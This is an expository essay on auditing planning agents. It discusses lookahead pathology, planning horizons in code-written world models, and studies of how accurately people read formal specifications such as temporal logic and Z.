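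Searching further ahead can lead to worse moves even when the rules are exactly right. Researchers found this in artificial two-player games in the 1980s and named it lookahead pathology. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, a 2010 analysis found it strongest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between neighboring positions, and coarse estimates of who is winning. It wasn't widespread in real games, but it occurred in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

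Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether more search can lead to worse decisions in Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures and averages the results. They generated games in which every position is a win or a loss, and varied the critical rate, the chance that a move other than the designated best one throws away a win. For each setting they ran 500 games up to 50 moves deep, with search budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.9, whether this happened depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

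For example, in a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, 100 percent of the positions after the right move and the opponent's reply are wins, compared with 50 percent after the wrong move. Two turns later the figures are 75 and 62.5 percent, and two turns after that they are about 69 and 66 percent. If the search explores evenly, the deeper positions also dominate the average because they outnumber the shallow ones, so the two moves look more and more alike.

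In chess, 40 to 50 percent of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9. This doesn't mean that chess programs get worse with more search, because the rate varies between positions in chess but is fixed in their games. They recommend plotting decision quality against search effort before relying on such a planner, and an auditor could ask for that plot.

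### Planning depth with code-written world models

Recent experiments with learned world models are consistent with this. In *InJePA* (2026), a navigation system reached its goal 64 percent of the time when it planned four steps ahead and 58 percent when it planned eight, while its prediction error grew by 19 percent between the fourth and eighth steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that, of three models, the one with the best one-step accuracy was the worst at a long-range task.

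World models written as code could avoid errors that grow with repeated predictions, because a correct program stays correct however many times the planner runs it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators from stated rules. The simulators matched the true worlds exactly in all 24 tests of 20 steps each. The researchers then used one to plan a 12-step software project, with points for shipped work and deductions for bugs and technical debt.

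| How the agent chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Three-step lookahead in the generated code | 7.5 |
| Three-step lookahead in the true world | 7.5 |
| Simple rule, no lookahead | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Two-step lookahead with a language model predicting each step | 0.0 |

The language model's score partly reflects formatting errors, because the system treated any unreadable prediction as no change. The match between the first two rows shows that the generated code was as good as the true world for planning three steps ahead. It doesn't show what either planner missed in the other nine steps, because both looked only three steps ahead. If shipping, fixing and refactoring are the only actions, there are 531,441 possible 12-step plans, few enough for a computer to check them all and find what the planners missed.

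With a longer horizon, the planner also uses parts of the code that testers may not have reached. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a board game with a tie-break rule that decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A generated program without this rule could get a perfect score on a test of random games. A player using an equivalent program won 40 percent of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with about 50 percent expected in an even match.

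In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of Atari games, which predicted for a planner what would follow if it held each action for 8 or 16 frames. They chose these lengths because the predictions were most accurate there. That is sensible for testing a simulator, but it doesn't take into account how long consequences take to arrive. An auditor would want to know how an agent's choices change as its horizon grows while the code stays the same, and none of these three studies measured this.

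### What a visible horizon tells an auditor

Defenders of readable code can answer that the horizon is a single number in the program, which an author can disclose like other settings. This answer is complete for the two small examples, because anyone can compare the penalty's five-step delay, which is written in the code, with the horizon of four steps.

The effects of a short planning horizon are harder to find by reading the task code when the code doesn't state the delay before a harm occurs. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per step, is 12 steps from its charger, and loses 100 points if it runs flat. With a ten-step horizon, the robot doesn't account for the penalty until it has ten units left, which is too few to get back. With a 15-step horizon, it accounts for the penalty while it can still return. The size of the battery makes no difference. The horizon has to cover the time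 between the agent's last chance to prevent the harm and the harm itself, and here that time depends on the map.

An auditor with the map can find the greatest distance to a charger and compare it with the planning horizon. If someone then blocks a corridor and the route back grows to 20 steps, the 15-step horizon is too short, even though the program hasn't changed. In a larger world model, the auditor would have to make this kind of check for every serious harm, including those that depend on several of the agent's own choices.

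Running the agent again with a longer horizon is a useful check, but it proves little if both runs choose the same action. In the penalty example, a two-step planner and a four-step planner both take the action. If the runs choose different actions, something beyond the shorter horizon affects the choice, and the auditor still has to find out whether it is a real consequence or an error in the world model.

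## How well people predict behavior from a formal specification

Most of the checks described so far depend on a person reading a program and working out what it will do. The best evidence on whether people can do this would be an experiment in which outsiders read an agent's code and predict its actions. None of the work on agent programs discussed above includes one, so the evidence here comes from people reading simpler things. Researchers have tested readers on temporal logic, which states rules about what must happen over time; on Z, a mathematical notation for describing what software should do; and on small formulas that predict a number, such as the price of an apartment.

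Readers in these studies were fairly good at interpreting a symbol or repeating a short calculation, but worse at noticing something that a specification failed to rule out, which is a large part of an auditor's job.

### A game of capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had 62 adults check rules for a grid game. The blue team must reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never move. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "between steps 0 and 20, stay at least two squares away from red". Participants saw a map and a set of rules and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, no plan can obey them, or some plan that obeys them loses.

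Suppose the rules require blue to reach the flag by step 20 and be home by step 30, but don't mention the red players. Many plans that follow these rules win, but blue could also follow them and walk into a red player, so the rules don't guarantee a win. A reader needs only one losing plan to see this, but has to think to look for one.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. They got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This average was higher than the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three answers, but lower than the roughly 50 percent expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 cases were valid.

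People tended to judge rules valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many readers looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias is a serious problem in an audit because people miss the dangerous cases.

On average, participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were highly confident in both cases. Participants more familiar with these methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

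The researchers showed some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors. The complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols.

The conditions were difficult because everyone was new to the game and most had no relevant training. Siu told MIT News that formal specifications might be interpretable in some restricted sense, "but not for anything close to practical system validation". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one game, but the claim that formal specifications are interpretable had even less support. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable. Three cited social science in support, and none had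 tested the claim on people other than the authors.

### Readers with training

Trained readers do better. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students in the last third of a course on the specification language Z. The students answered 89 percent of the questions about mathematical symbols correctly and 79 percent of those about "if ... then" statements. They scored 83 percent on a single "if ... then" and 66 percent when one was nested inside another, and a planning agent involves much deeper nesting.

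The students had taken a course in reading this notation, but their lowest score, 63 percent, was on operations that left some cases undefined. There they had to notice a gap, as participants did in the capture-the-flag game.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between English and linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events. They began the study after watching a roboticist briefly introduce the logic and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

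| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Some errors came from words that look familiar. In this logic, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 showed signs of thinking that red could stay on forever. Students also misread an operator called `after`, and results seemed to improve when the next class used the name `next_state` instead.

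These error rates are probably higher than a reader's average, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had already exposed misunderstandings. The writing errors still matter for checking an agent's actions against a safety specification, because someone has to write the specification, and people who do research with such formulas got more than a quarter of the writing questions wrong.

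Some experimental evidence also supports the worry that names make readers assume too much. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) tested whether people make the same mistakes with Z as they do with ordinary language. The results suggest that a formula's subject matter and its use of negatives affect how people reason about it. According to Siu and colleagues, trained readers fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things. However, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer cite a 1997 experiment that found some evidence that comments improved readers' scores.

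### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Tom's friend could predict the restaurant agent's choice with a short sum. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a similar kind of prediction in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants in four experiments. People estimated what a model would predict for the price of a New York apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

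The model was a weighted sum. Some participants saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the result. All participants saw the same apartments, and the model's predictions were almost always the same across versions, so any difference in participants' behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

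People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, which is good evidence that readers can predict a small, visible calculation. Seeing the weights of the eight-feature model gave no such advantage. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing that model's predictions than the other groups.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than participants who saw only the prediction did. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

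The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note saying its layout was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who could see the weights were also better at correcting the mistake in an experiment where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model.

An auditor could easily copy that last step. Before looking at the agent's probabilities and utilities, Tom could write down which restaurant he would want it to choose in several situations, including strange ones. Otherwise he may follow the arithmetic correctly but never ask whether −10 is a sensible value for a bad meal.

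### From formulas to agent programs

A defender of readable agents can fairly object that participants in the capture-the-flag study could only read the rules, while an auditor with a program can change a number, run it and see what happens. The auditor can also query the program. In the example of Alice's hike, the auditor could simulate her whole walk, condition on a fall, and use exact enumeration to list every route that ends in one, with its probability. Participants who overlooked losing plans needed this kind of list.

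Another difference that favors programs is that a reader of a set of rules has to consider every plan the rules allow. An agent program assigns a probability to each action, so the auditor of Tom's agent has to consider only two restaurants.

But the game was also simpler than most agent programs. The red players stood still, and nothing happened by chance. A participant could settle the question by finding one losing plan that obeyed the rules. An auditor who finds a harmful plan in an agent's world model still has to work out whether the agent would choose it.

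Running the program doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward approval either. An auditor who tries ten ordinary situations and sees ten good actions is doing much the same thing as a participant who found one winning plan. Queries about failure are better, but in large problems they rely on samplers, which can miss a rare fall as Tom's agent missed the allergy.

Using these tools well also takes more knowledge than reading the code does. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* concluded in 2018 that even proficient power users would, for the time being, need to know "intimately" how such a system works. The comparison with temporal logic gives good reason to doubt that readers will notice a dangerous case without help, and to distrust their confidence that they would have noticed it. It doesn't show that people would predict only 45 percent of an agent's actions.

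### Making readers work through examples

The obvious remedy is to have people try out behaviors before they judge a specification. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults and a similar game. The blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each participant judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid.

Two of the groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before answering. They needed three winning routes to call the rules valid, or one losing route to call them invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules.

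| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes that software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took and had little visible benefit. Without the software check, 34 percent of the routes people drew broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate.

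The design may have encouraged the mistake it was meant to prevent. When the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. People can easily mistake three correct winning routes for proof that blue always wins. But the bias toward approval wasn't significant in this study, so it may depend on the task or the answers offered.

One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the target in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding such edge cases, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, and having software show readers unusual cases. Longer training might also help, since their study lasted only one session and, in Vinter's work, years of experience predicted accuracy better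 than the type of training did.

### Labeling behavior instead of reading rules

People who can't reliably read or write a rule may still recognize acceptable behavior. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a system that works out a rule from such judgments. The system keeps a list of all the formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the user's answers so far. It then picks two formulas, finds a sequence of events that only one of them allows, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

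In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The user accepts "pick up, deliver" and rejects "pick up, pick up, deliver". Rejecting the second sequence rules out a formula that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup. The system found the intended rule after 16 labels and one hint in plain language, or after 20 labels without the hint.

Roy and Huang tested 36 rules. When the system compared its best guess with every remaining formula, it found the right rule, or an equivalent one, in all 180 runs. It needed 16.2 labels on average when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments such as a taxi service.

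A faster version stopped after comparing only three rival formulas. In the simulated environments, it ended with a wrong rule 135 times across four ways of ordering the rivals. Testing those rules on 60 random runs exposed three of the errors, and testing them on 300 runs exposed 21. A person checking the rules against ordinary behavior would therefore probably have approved most of them.

The users in these experiments were simulated too, and they never gave a wrong label. A single wrong label can permanently eliminate the intended rule, and if a real person mislabeled one sequence in 20, the chance of labeling 16 in a row correctly would be about 44 percent. The rules were also small, with at most seven parts. Allowing slightly larger ones produced 31 million candidates in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

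*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) provides some evidence from real users, who taught a robot to set a dinner table by demonstrating the task and judging the robot's attempts. The rules the robot learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended ones, which is close but could still allow important errors.

Users also have to label bad behavior. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that if every example is acceptable, the shortest formula that fits them all permits everything. Collecting bad examples from real cars or medical devices could hurt someone, so a simulator is safer.

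For an agent audit, this method could help Tom produce a safety specification without writing logic, and a verifier could then check the agent's actions against it. He couldn't use the specification to predict what the agent will do, and he would still depend on the learner to query him about strange cases he hadn't thought of.

### AI systems that help the reader

Language models can now write a specification, explain it and look for mistakes in it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses them to turn requirements written in ordinary language into formulas and to explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents. It also discusses timeline pictures for readers who don't know the logic. These are sensible aids, but Siu and colleagues' participants did no better when they had English translations.

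Researchers studying AI-written specifications and explanations often ask people what they think of them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated specifications written with a language model about as highly as the reference versions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how AI-written explanations affect perceived understanding and perceived trust. High ratings are weak evidence that people can audit an agent's behavior. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which people performed very poorly with explanations of AI systems even when they reported more understanding and trust.

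Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, describe a system that translates AI-written Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the English keeps details a free-form summary might drop. A language model compares this English with the user's original request, highlights lines that may not match, and generates questions about them for the user. After the user answers, software checks the code against the approved description.

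The team first studied 394 bugs in code from two recent language models. Two experienced programmers judged that 325 of the bugs were recognizable in the English version. Nearly half of those arose because the request left something unspecified, such as whether to keep certain records. This suggests that many bugs are visible to someone who can't program. But unlike a typical auditor, the programmers knew there was a bug to find, because they also had the failed tests and error messages.

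With the complete system, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 29–73 percent to 65–94 percent. Those figures are for code after review and repair, so they don't measure how well a reader could have predicted what the original code would do. They are still a better measure than ratings. An agent's world model could go through the same process, but the English description would have to cover its probabilities as well as its steps.

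An AI assistant could also search for cases that people overlook. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) studies whether language models can write examples that a specification should accept and others it should reject. Such help suits agent programs particularly well because the auditor can check the assistant's findings. If the assistant reports that the delivery agent will use the pedestrian street once it has 21 parcels, the auditor can run the program with 21 parcels instead of trusting the assistant's explanation. The auditor can't check a report of no harmful cases this way, and has to judge how thorough the search was.
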